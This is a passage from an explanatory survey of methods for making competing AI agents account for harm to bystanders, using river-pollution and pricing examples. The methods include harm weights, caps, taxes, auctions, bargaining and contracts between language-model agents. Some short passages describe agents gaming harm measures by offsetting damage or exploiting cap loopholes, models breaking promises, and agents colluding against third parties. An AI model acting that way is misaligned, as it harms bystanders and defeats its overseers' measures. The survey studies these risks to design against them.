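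Putting the task first also fails when the task is profit. A robot often has several routes that are about equally good for its task, so the penalty can decide between them. But Dirty earns firm A 2 or 3 more than Clean, so if profit strictly comes first, the penalty never affects the choice.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that no robot's task reward depends on what the others do, and that a robot acting alone causes little or no harm. Neither assumption holds in the river example, where A's profit depends on B's choice and each plant can hurt the farmer by itself. If owners had to pay their robots' shares of the blame, the owner of the robot with the small shelf would object to paying 1.2 for a blockage the robot didn't cause, and every owner would have a reason to misreport what its agent could have done. An outside body with access to the data could divide the blame, especially if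 it had the power to charge for harm.

A developer training only its own agent doesn't need to divide the loss. A penalty in training is not a payment, so the penalties on different agents needn't add up to the farmer's loss. When either plant's waste is enough to kill the fish, A's developer could penalise its agent the full 6 for running Dirty, as if B were Clean. This requires no information from B, and A is penalised for polluting even when B pollutes too. But if B keeps polluting, A may give up profit without helping the farmer.

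### Losses nobody reports

Bystanders often can't say what they have lost, because they don't know about the harm or nobody can reach them. A developer can calculate some losses from what people do, without asking them. The kettle buyers' loss of 280 was calculated from how many people buy at each price. A developer could estimate the fish farmer's loss by multiplying the number of dead fish by the market price of each, but that would leave out any damage to the river.

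Other losses need somebody's judgement. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's penalty formula can come from the designer or from human feedback. Beckers and colleagues allow someone else to judge how well off the affected person is, as when a parent decides whether going without ice cream harms a child. Relying on someone else's judgement is riskier when the judge works for the firm causing the harm, because a low estimate saves the firm money.

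Even good data can't show what would have happened to the same person under the baseline. In a trial of the two treatments, 50% of patients would recover without treatment and 80% would recover with either one. Those figures fit any level of harm from 0 to 0.2, since the 20% who died after treatment might all have recovered without it, or none might have. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate such an upper limit when the causes are unknown, and a cautious developer could use that limit as the estimate of harm.

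Some decisions require a more accurate estimate of the farmer's loss than others. When both firms switch to Dirty, the farmer loses three times what they gain, so the estimate could be 60% too low and still show that the switch does more harm than good. A's agent has much less room for error if B is already running Dirty, because A's gain from switching then equals the farmer's extra loss. At a harm weight of 1, even a slight underestimate would make Dirty the better choice for A's agent.

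## Adding harm to an agent's reward

Once a developer has an estimate of what the fish farmer loses, it can subtract that loss from the agent's reward. A general formula for agent *i* is

*Rᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *a* Σ *rⱼ* − *wHᵢ*.

Here *rᵢ* is the agent's own reward, such as the day's profit. The sum runs over the other players, and *a* is how much a unit of their reward counts compared with a unit of the agent's own. *Hᵢ* is the loss the agent causes to bystanders, measured against a baseline the developer chooses, and *w* is the harm weight. For an agent trained on profit alone, *a* and *w* are both zero.

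Raising *a* cannot replace raising *w*, because an agent that gives weight to its rivals' interests can still ignore the farmer's. In some markets, such an agent treats outsiders worse than a selfish agent would.

### Agents that care about other players

Some people dislike falling behind others, and some also feel uncomfortable about getting ahead. Economists call this inequity aversion. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built it into the reward of learning agents. With *N* players, each agent trains on

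*rᵢ* − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0).

The *α* term grows as other players get further ahead of the agent, like envy, and the *β* term grows as the agent gets further ahead of them, like guilt.

In a game called Cleanup, five agents earn rewards by collecting apples. The apples stop growing when waste builds up in the water supply, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. Selfish agents failed to keep the water clean. When all five had the guilt term, two of them cleaned consistently and the group did much better. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it did in a game about over-picking. There, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining the others, though the fines wasted much of what the group earned.

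The benefit of guilt disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty. Similarly, if a penalty for pollution arrives only when fish die, weeks after the discharge, the agent may never connect the penalty to the discharge. The developer should therefore estimate the harm and penalise it at the time of the discharge.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a different idea from psychology. A person's *social value orientation* is how they prefer to split rewards between themselves and others. The researchers express a split as an angle,

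*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

so that 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° an equal split, and 90° that the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual split is from it.

They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table shows averages for their version of Cleanup. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

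| Population | Group's total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | −10 | 0.16 |
| All aiming for equal shares (45°) | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists split into many givers and a few takers, because some agents had to accept the apples that the others were trying to give away. Mixed populations did not split this way. In a second game, about over-picking, the altruists collected more than the mixed populations, but their shares were again very unequal.

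Neither formula includes anyone outside the game. Waste affects the rewards in Cleanup because the players' own apples depend on the water. If the waste flowed to a village instead, the harm to the villagers would not change either reward.

The two firms on the river earn equal profits when both run Clean and when both run Dirty, so there is no envy or guilt in either case, and the angle is 45° in both. Strong guilt could stop a firm from switching first. Running Dirty against a Clean rival would be worth 6 − 4*β*, which, if *β* is above ½, is less than the 4 from staying Clean. But Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with *α* at 5 and *β* at 0.05. With those values, running Dirty against a Clean rival is still worth 5.8, and envy lowers the value of running Clean against a Dirty rival from 2 to −18.

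Buyers may do even worse, because sellers that care about fairness to each other would make a more stable cartel. A kettle shop that undercuts a shared price of 15 raises its profit from 125 to 240 and leaves its rival with nothing, so guilt cancels the gain if *β* is above about 0.48. An agent with a 45° target also incurs no penalty at any price the shops share, and loses reward when it undercuts.

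### Counting what others can still do

In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) extended concern to anyone who shares the agent's environment, whether or not they compete with it. In their setting, the agent finishes its task before other people or programs act. The agent can't instruct or pay them, and they don't change their habits in response to it.

The method judges how the agent leaves things by what the others can still achieve. A *value function*, *V*(*s*), gives the total reward that somebody can expect from then on if things are in state *s*. The designer may not know who will come next or what they will want, so the agent gets several possible value functions, each with a probability *P*(*V*). At every step it earns *c*₁ times its ordinary reward. If it finishes in state *s*′, it also earns

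*γ* × *c*₂ × *F*(*s*′),

where *γ* discounts later rewards and *F* is the value of that state to the others. Alamdari and colleagues call *c*₁ and *c*₂ "caring coefficients". They tried three versions of *F*.

| Version | *F*(*s*′) |
|---|---|
| Average | Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′) |
| Worst case | the lowest *V*(*s*′) among the possible value functions |
| Losses only | Σ *P*(*V*) × min{*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)}, where *s*₀ is the starting state |

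The average and worst-case versions reward an agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. The losses-only version amounts to a harm penalty, because

min{*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)} = *V*(*s*₀) − max{0, *V*(*s*₀) − *V*(*s*′)}.

The agent can't change *V*(*s*₀), so it can only reduce the other part, the loss measured against the starting state. Without discounting, *c*₂/*c*₁ is the harm weight.

In one test, six agents with different entrances to a room all wanted to play with the same doll. The first agent had to decide where to leave it. Without any concern for others, it took the doll out of the room. With the average version, it left the doll near most of the others, and with the worst-case version, it minimised the distance for the agent furthest away. When only losses counted, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one agent.

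The researchers also compared their method with a simpler one, adapted from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, that rewards an agent for preserving its *own* ability to do other tasks later. Such methods are appealing because the designer doesn't need to know anything about other people. The researchers tested both methods in a simulated kitchen where every action takes one step. The table shows the agent's extra steps, then the effect on the next cook.

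| Task | No concern for others | Own future options | Considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0; next cook can't finish | 1; no effect | 1; no effect |
| Peanuts | 0; next cook can't finish | 1; next cook can't finish | 2; no effect |
| Salt | 0; next cook can't finish | 1; one extra step | 1; no effect |
| Cookies | 0; no effect | 1; two steps saved | 1; two steps saved |

Preserving its own options was enough to make the agent close the fridge in the salad task. It was not enough in the peanut task, where the agent had no allergy and so wiped the kitchen down without disinfecting it, or in the salt task, where the agent was tall and put the salt on a shelf that the next cook struggled to reach. The fish farmer faces a more extreme version of this problem. A plant runs just as well if the river beside it is dead, so an agent that protects only its own options has no reason to treat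 the waste.

Making an agent care more about others can lower average reward or leave a third agent worse off. In a workshop game, a small caring coefficient made the agent return a shared key, which reduced its own reward slightly and helped the next agent a lot. A large coefficient made it haul extra materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell. In another test, an agent that cared ten times as much about a gardener as about itself gave up 50 points of reward to fence off the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving larger coefficients to groups with lower expected rewards in a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), but they report no new experiments.

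The hardest part in practice is supplying the value functions. All the experiments took place in small grid worlds, and in most of them the agent knew exactly what the next agent wanted. If the designer's guesses about the value functions are wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to help. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, so a coefficient of 1 means something different for each person. Some harm is to what people believe, as when an invented quote misleads a supplier. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to avoid some harm of this kind, but only in certain cases.

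The assumption that others have fixed habits fits the farmer, who can't do much about the waste, but not a rival. When two robots moved at once in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's delivery test, the considerate reward did worse than ignoring side effects. They attribute this to each robot becoming less cautious because its share of the joint penalty was smaller.

### How large the weight has to be

The 2021 version of *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, includes a test with two agents in the workshop at the same time, though only one is learning. They share one key, and each loses a point per step.

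| Learning agent's behaviour | Its reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the learning agent's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so the learning agent returns it if the weight on harm is above 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the learning agent's reward by 8 and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so the weight must be above 1. In general, an agent avoids a harm when the weight is greater than its own gain divided by the loss it would cause.

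The same rule applies on the river. If firm A's agent counts the loss of 3 from its own plant at weight *w*, its rewards become:

| Rival's choice | A's reward from Clean | A's reward from Dirty | Clean is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 6 − 3*w* | *w* > 2/3 |
| Dirty | 2 | 5 − 3*w* | *w* > 1 |

When both agents have a weight between 2/3 and 1, each does best by copying the other, so both Clean and both Dirty are equilibria. At a weight of 0.8, each agent's reward is 4 if both run Clean and 2.6 if both run Dirty, but training won't necessarily lead them to the better one. If B runs Dirty on a fraction *q* of days, Dirty beats Clean for A by an average of

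2 + *q* − 3*w*.

At a weight of 0.8, this is positive when *q* is above 0.4. Two identical agents that start by running Dirty on half of all days will push each other towards Dirty, while two that start at 30% will settle on Clean. A developer that controls both agents could get them to settle on Clean just by having them run Dirty less often at the start, but rival developers can't count on that.

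A weight above 1 makes Clean the better choice whatever the rival does. It counts the farmer's money for slightly more than the firm's. A weight above 1 is also needed to deter any harm that simply moves money from a bystander to the principal. For example, a vending agent that withholds $300 in refunds gains exactly what its customers lose, so at a weight of 1 it would be indifferent between paying and not paying.

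Concern for the rival can help the farmer a little here, since running Dirty also takes business from the rival. If A's agent counted B's profit as much as its own, any positive harm weight would be enough against a Clean rival, and a weight of 2/3 would be enough against a Dirty one. But this help is accidental, and in the kettle market the same concern hurts the buyers.

### A cap instead of a weight

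To choose a weight for harm, a developer must decide how much profit the agent should give up to avoid killing one fish. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) notes that this is difficult when the task and the harm are measured in different units. A developer can instead set a maximum amount of harm, *d*, and train the agent to earn as much as it can within that limit.

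The usual method turns the cap back into a weight, but one that adjusts itself. The agent trains on its profit minus *λ* times the harm, where *λ* is called a *multiplier*. After each round of training, the developer's program compares the measured harm, *C*, with the cap:

new *λ* = max{0, *λ* + *η*(*C* − *d*)}.

The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the cap and falls, to no lower than zero, while harm is below the cap. The step size *η* sets how fast the multiplier changes.

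Suppose firm B always runs Dirty, and A's developer allows A's plant to cause an average loss of 0.6 a day, which is equivalent to one Dirty day in five. The multiplier starts at 0 and *η* is 0.1. For simplicity, the program updates the multiplier daily and the agent adapts at once. Each Dirty day raises the multiplier by 0.1 × (3 − 0.6) = 0.24. After five Dirty days it reaches 1.20, which is above the critical weight of 1, so the agent switches to Clean without the developer having had to work out that weight. Each Clean day then lowers the multiplier by 0.06. After four Clean days it is 0.96, so the agent runs Dirty once and the cycle repeats.

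The cap must be achievable. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes in its analysis of multipliers that some policy keeps the agents below every cap with room to spare. Competition can easily break this condition. If the cap covered the farmer's total loss and stood at 2, A could not meet it, because B's waste alone costs the farmer 3. A's multiplier would then rise without limit, and its agent would eventually give up any amount of profit to prevent a trace of harm. B could drive A out of business just by polluting, so a cap on A's agent should cover only the harm that A causes.

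Several research teams published multi-agent versions of this method in 2026, but none quite fits rival firms. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier but uses their average when the agents choose actions, so the agents have to share information. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's situation, which rules out competitive games.

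*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because its agents have separate rewards and share a single cap. Its method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier for the whole group and learns what share of the penalty each agent should bear. It tries a set of shares for a few training updates, checks how the agents' total reward changes, then discards those updates and adjusts the shares. In one task, three buildings had to keep their combined electricity demand under a limit. LiRA gave larger shares of the penalty to two buildings that were cooling more than they needed to, and they cut back. In each of four tasks, with between 3 and 400 agents, LiRA had the highest average total reward, by up to 29%.

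That total counts only the agents, so the cap is outsiders' only protection. A cap also gives an agent no reason to do less harm than the cap allows. In a task about harvesting a shared resource, Cao and colleagues credit LiRA with "more effective use of available budget", which helps the harvesters but would not help a bystander. Someone also has to see every agent's reward and run trial copies of the agents' training, which rival firms would not permit.

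Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another way to avoid choosing a weight. The agent reduces harm as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of its task reward, called the *slack*. On the river, a slack of 2 is enough for A to run Clean against a Clean rival, and a slack of 3 is enough against a Dirty one. The principal knows in advance the most task reward it can lose, which may make it more willing to adopt the method. But the agent would give up its whole slack to prevent a trivial harm, and would let a disaster happen if preventing it meant giving up slightly more. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

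### Agents that freeze or cheat

Too large a penalty can make an agent stop doing its job. Suppose even a Clean plant warms the river slightly and costs the farmer 0.5. Against a Dirty rival, running Clean is worth 2 − 0.5*w*, while closing the plant is worth 0. A developer who set the weight *w* to 10 as a precaution would get an agent that closes the plant, when any weight between 1.2 and 4 would have made it run Clean.

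Groups can also freeze when everyone receives the same penalty. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle, where one needs to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three are penalised equally for a collision, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. Zheng and colleagues instead use a simulation to calculate how strongly each robot's actions affected the violation, and divide the penalty accordingly. Their robots completed the transport task safely between 1.6 and 5.1 times as often as robots trained with other methods for handling caps, though all of the robots were on the same team.

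With the considerate reward, an agent may have a reason never to finish, because the penalty comes only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, finishing is possible and there is no discounting. A trading or pricing agent that earns money every day doesn't meet the first condition, so its developer should penalize harm as it occurs.

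An agent can also learn to lower its measured harm without harming bystanders any less. Alamdari and colleagues note that even their version that counts only losses might let an agent do damage and then "just enough good" to make up for it. For example, an agent could poison some of the farmer's fish, deliver free feed and be scored as harmless, even though the farmer never agreed to the exchange.

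The choice of measure creates other loopholes. A cap on average harm allows one Dirty day in every five, as in the worked example. If a single Dirty day is enough to kill the fish, the agent can stay within its cap and still ruin the farmer. Zheng and colleagues' measure adds a penalty only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the same run. That makes sense for a collision, but a polluter trained this way could repeat its worst discharge for the rest of the run without further penalty. A developer would do better to cap both the daily harm and the total.

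### When only one agent holds back

Even a well-designed penalty affects only the agents trained with it. Suppose A's agent always runs Clean, while B's agent is still trained only on profit and runs Dirty.

| | Both Dirty | Only A restrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Firm B | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Fish farmer | −6 | −3 | +3 |
| Everyone together | 4 | 5 | +1 |

Restraint by one agent halves the farmer's loss, even if the other agent doesn't join in. But A's principal pays for the whole improvement and ends up with a third as much profit as B's. The benefit to the farmer could also shrink over time. If B used its extra profit to double its output, and its waste doubled too, the farmer would be back to losing 6.

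The harm penalty is part of the agent's reward in training, but it never appears in the firm's accounts. A principal comparing two agents sees only that one of them earns less. Imagine a large number of firms that meet in pairs on different rivers, with a fraction *x* of them using restrained agents. On average a restrained agent earns

4*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 2*x*,

and an unrestrained one earns

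6*x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 + *x*.

The unrestrained agents earn 3 − *x* more than the restrained ones, a gap of at least 2 no matter how many firms are restrained. If principals copy whatever earns the most, restraint disappears. Hughes and colleagues found a similar weakness in their guilty agents. They call these agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Cleanup depended on the whole group having the guilt term.

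Restraint on prices is easier to sustain because buyers can switch sellers. If one kettle shop always charges 11, its rival has to match that price or lose every customer. Both give up the same profit, so the restrained shop doesn't fall behind. A developer can therefore add buyers' losses to a pricing agent's reward without losing the market to a competitor, provided the principal will accept a lower profit. The farmer can't put the same pressure on a rival plant, so the owner of the Clean plant needs something that also changes B's payoff, such as a charge on waste.

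## Charging for harm, and contracts that count outsiders

A charge on waste changes both firms' profits, however their developers trained the agents. Suppose the government collects a fee *t* each time a plant runs Dirty. Firm A's profits become:

| Rival's choice | A's profit from Clean | A's profit from Dirty | Clean is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 6 − *t* | *t* > 2 |
| Dirty | 2 | 5 − *t* | *t* > 3 |

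Any fee above 3 makes Clean the better choice for A whatever B does. A charge equal to the harm an action does to others is called a *Pigouvian tax*, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Here the tax would be 3, the farmer's loss from each Dirty plant. That leaves A indifferent between Clean and Dirty when B runs Dirty, so the government should charge slightly more.

The fee affects A's choice in the same way as a harm weight of *t*/3, but it also appears in the firm's accounts. Suppose a fraction *x* of the firms that meet in pairs on different rivers use restrained agents. At a fee of 3.5, a restrained agent still earns 2 + 2*x* on average, but an unrestrained one now earns 1.5 + *x*. Principals who copy whatever earns the most will copy the restrained agents. An agent trained purely on profit after the fee will also learn to run Clean, even if its developer doesn't know about the farmer.

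A fee that is too low can leave the harm unchanged. At a fee of 2.5, there are two equilibria, one where both firms choose Clean and one where both choose Dirty. If the firms settle on Dirty, the government collects 5 a day and the farmer still loses 6.

According to Ng and colleagues, a central authority needs a fairly accurate price for the harm and the power to make those who cause it pay. It has to have that power over every competitor. If B's plant is across a border where there is no fee, B can still run Dirty and take business from A.

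Most pollution is a matter of degree, and some may be worth tolerating. Ng and colleagues describe oil refineries that can each produce up to 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of 20 cents a litre. Emissions climb steeply at high output, and each ton does $190 of damage. The second refinery emits twice as much as the first at any output. The table gives the most profitable output for each refinery under their formula, with and without an emissions tax of $190 a ton.

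| | First refinery | Second refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, no tax | 100 million litres | 100 million litres |
| Daily output, taxed | 63 million litres | 51 million litres |
| Daily emissions, no tax | 101,000 tons | 202,000 tons |
| Daily emissions, taxed | 15,500 tons | 12,500 tons |

The tax cuts emissions by around 90% and fuel by less than half, and the dirtier refinery cuts back more. The government could get almost the same result by issuing permits for 28,000 tons and letting the refineries trade them. Under this *cap-and-trade* system, the government has to choose the total amount of pollution, and the market sets the price.

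### Learning the tax

LOPT, the method from Hua and colleagues, trains a program called a tax planner to find the right charges by trial and error. At every step the planner sees the whole environment and every agent's action. It then sets two rates for each agent, a tax rate *θᵢ* and an allowance rate *δᵢ*, which change the agent's reward *rᵢ* by

−*θᵢrᵢ* + *δᵢ* Σ *θⱼrⱼ*.

The first term takes a share of the agent's reward. The second gives the agent a share of the sum, which is the pool of everything collected. The planner's reward is the total of all the agents' rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance. The agents learn from their after-tax rewards.

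Hua and colleagues prove that suitable rates exist, and that a planner maximising the total will reach something "qualitatively equivalent" to the ideal Pigouvian tax. Both proofs ignore the agents' influence on one another, which is a large omission when the agents are competitors, so the experiments matter more.

One test game is Escape Room. An agent that goes through the door earns 10, but the door opens only if enough other agents are pulling a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best total is 9 with two agents, where one has to pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, where two have to. Selfish agents never escape, because each waits for another to pull it.

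Suppose the planner taxes away half the winner's 10 and gives it to the agent at the lever. The winner keeps 5 and the lever-puller ends up with 4 instead of −1, so both jobs are worth doing. LOPT learned to tax winners and reward lever-pullers, and it reached the best total in both versions. An earlier method, in which agents learn to reward one another directly, came close but was less stable.

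In Cleanup, the game about apples and dirty water, LOPT came close to the best total with two agents. With five agents on a larger map, it did better than the three methods Hua and colleagues compared it with. In one run, two of the five agents harvested apples full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and relied on allowances, and two did some of each.

Everyone affected by these games was also a player. In the river example, a planner rewarded only for the two firms' profits would have no reason to tax Dirty. If the designer included the farmer's losses in the total, the planner could learn to take more than 60% of a Dirty plant's profit and none of a Clean plant's. A would then earn less than 2 from running Dirty against a Dirty rival, so Clean would be the better choice.

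The planner also needs to see every agent's reward at every step. A developer can arrange that when it trains all the agents itself, but a tax authority sees profits only later and in much less detail. LOPT is therefore better suited to working out a tax in simulation than to collecting one from rival firms.

### Paying agents to hold back

Someone can also pay an agent for avoiding harm. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulates an agent travelling along a line towards a goal. It can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that costs it time but removes pollution. The agent cares only about arriving quickly. Pollution builds up and harms a second party, which can offer the agent money. (Helou calls this second party the principal, but it is in the fish farmer's position.)

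Without payments, the agent nearly always moved fast. A payment for each detour, the same at every point on the line, led it to take detours early in the trip. Pollution fell, and the two parties' combined reward rose significantly. Helou reports the results only as graphs. The agent had no competitors, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when paying one firm affects another.

The paper also describes a way to find the smallest payment the agent will accept. The paying party offers a fixed amount over many rounds, checks how often the agent accepts, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible amounts each time. If B always runs Dirty, the search would settle near 3, the difference between A's 5 from Dirty and 2 from Clean. Helou proves that this approach achieves nearly the best combined reward in the long run, provided the agent doesn't keep turning down offers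 that would benefit it. But a shrewd agent might keep refusing 3 in the hope of being offered 5.

With two firms, the farmer has to offer a flat payment of more than 3 per firm to be sure that both run Clean. The total is more than 6, which is more than the pollution costs. Payments between 2 and 3 per firm would keep both on Clean once they were there, but might not get them to switch. A fee has the same effect on the firms' choices and costs the farmer nothing.

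### Auctions that count the neighbours

Suppose two delivery firms' agents bid for the right to use a loading bay at night. The bay is worth 10 to firm A and 8 to firm B. A's lorries would cost the neighbours 5 in lost sleep, while B's electric vans would not disturb them. In a standard second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auctioneer could instead subtract the neighbours' loss from A's bid, reducing it to 5, so B would win with its bid of 8.

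| | Neighbours ignored | Neighbours counted |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B |
| Price paid to the seller | 8 | 5 |
| Winner's profit | 2 | 3 |
| Neighbours' loss | 5 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 5 | 8 |

B's price of 5 comes from the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, named after three economists. Everyone affected reports what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each participant *i* then pays

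(the best total the others could have had without *i*) − (the total the others actually get).

Without B, A would have won, and the others' total would have been 10 − 5 = 5. When B wins, the others get 0, so B pays 5. If A's lorries cost the neighbours only 1, A would win with 9 against 8 and pay 8 − (−1) = 9, which is B's bid plus the harm to the neighbours.

Ng and colleagues give the standard proof that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule. A bidder's report affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. They add that truthful reporting may be harder to achieve when agents are still learning what each outcome is worth to them, as many trading agents would be.

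This depends on someone reporting the neighbours' loss. A's agent would gain by reporting zero. The seller would also be a poor choice, because its revenue depends on the loss it reports. If it reports a loss of *H* below 2, A wins and pays 8 + *H*. If it reports more than 2, B wins and pays 10 − *H*. The seller earns the most, almost 10, by reporting just under 2, while the neighbours still lose 5.

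If the neighbours could report their own loss for free, they would have a reason to exaggerate it. The VCG rule prevents this by charging them. Without the neighbours, the bay would go to A and be worth 10 to the two bidders. With them, it goes to B and is worth 8, so the neighbours pay 2. If they would lose only 1 from the noise, they are better off putting up with it than paying 2 to stop it.

The neighbours then have to pay 2 for the quiet they already had. Ng and colleagues' guarantee that nobody loses by taking part holds only if no outcome has a negative value for anyone, which isn't true when people face harm. Their example of an owner who has to pay to keep her own property has the same problem. One of their solutions adjusts the payment so that the owner pays nothing if nothing changes.

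A similar adjustment works for the loading bay. If the auctioneer reduces the neighbours' payment by 2 in every case, they pay nothing when B wins and receive 2 when A wins. They still have no reason to lie, because they would accept 2 in return for A's lorries only if they valued quiet at less than 2. This version protects the neighbours better, but someone must first decide that they are entitled to a quiet street.

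### Bargaining over the river

The economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected by a harm can sometimes bargain their way out of it without a tax. When both firms switch from Dirty to Clean, their combined profit falls by 2 and the farmer saves 6. The farmer can therefore offer them anything between 2 and 6, and everyone gains. For example, the farmer could pay each firm 1.5:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Fish farmer |
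|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dirty, no deal | 5 | 5 | −6 |
| Both Clean, farmer pays each firm 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −3 |

The deal has to be binding, because otherwise A could secretly switch back to Dirty, make 6 from the plant and perhaps keep the 1.5 as well. An enforceable contract costs the farmer half as much as flat payments of 3 to each firm, because it takes effect only if both firms sign. Flat payments have to be large enough to make switching worthwhile for each firm even when its rival is Dirty.

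Now suppose the farmer has a legal right to clean water. The firms would need the farmer's permission to pollute. They could offer at most their gain of 2, and the farmer would want at least 6, so both plants stay Clean and the farmer pays nothing. The river is clean in both cases, and the legal right determines who pays. This result is known as the Coase theorem, and as Ng and colleagues state it, it holds only if the rights are fully allocated and bargaining costs nothing.

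In practice, bargaining is expensive when the harm is spread across many people. Suppose the loss of 6 falls on 600 households instead of one farmer, so each loses 0.01. Finding them, agreeing on an offer and collecting the money could easily cost more than the 4 that the deal is worth. Each household would also prefer to let the others pay, since it gets the clean water anyway. The two firms can reach an agreement with each other much more easily, and they would agree to run Dirty.

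### What contracts and mediators do for language models

Language-model agents can already write and sign contracts with one another. The most direct comparison of contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models played each game on its own and then with one of these additions:

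- *Repetition*: the same players meet again and can see one another's recent choices.
- *Reputation*: each player meets new partners, who can see what it did before. In the fuller version, they can also see what its earlier partners had done.
- *Mediation*: a player can let a third party choose for it. The third party's plan is public and depends on who else has handed over the choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could cooperate if both players have done so and defect otherwise.
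- *Contracts*: players agree in advance on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a version and the group voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the result when everybody defects and 1 is the result when everybody cooperates. The last column shows what happened when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most.

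| Addition | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, nearly all the models defected almost every time, and competition for users made the result worse. When one of these was added, competition made the models cooperate almost completely. Nothing similar supported restraint on the river.

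But the scores count only the players. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if play is likely enough to continue. The two kettle shops both earn more at a price of 15 than at 11, so the theorem guarantees that a mediator or a contract can hold the price at 15, at the buyers' expense.

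The theorem doesn't help the fish farmer, because no outcome is better for both firms than both running Dirty, and mediation and repetition don't change the payoffs. Contracts can change them because they let players transfer money, so a farmer who was a party to the contract could pay the firms enough to make Clean worth more than 5 to each.

Tewolde acknowledges the gap in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, writing that evaluations also need to ask "who benefits and who bears the costs". The group is studying whether these additions also make it easier to collude against third parties. A simple first test would be to add a silent third party to each game and record its losses without including them in the players' scores.

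CT-Bench examines more closely how the wording of a contract affects the result. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, put two copies of the same model on a small board of coloured squares. Each player starts with plenty of chips of one colour and none of the other, and must pay a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep the promise. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

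The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a short program that listed which player would pay for which square. The program made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge model reread the conversation each turn to check whether the agreement covered the move.

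On boards where each player needed the other's help, the two versions had opposite effects:

| Contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |
| Code | 79% |

Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. Players with the ordinary-language version more often assumed it was enough and stopped trading. A contract with the fish farmer would probably have a similar problem if it only required the firms to keep the river clean. It would work better with a limit on each plant's daily discharge, a meter to check it and an automatic payment if the plant exceeded the limit.

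Contracts helped the weaker player most. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the code version raised the dependent player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. That is encouraging for bystanders, who usually have the weaker position, but Wyse and colleagues' game has no bystanders. The dependent player was a party to the contract and had chips to trade.

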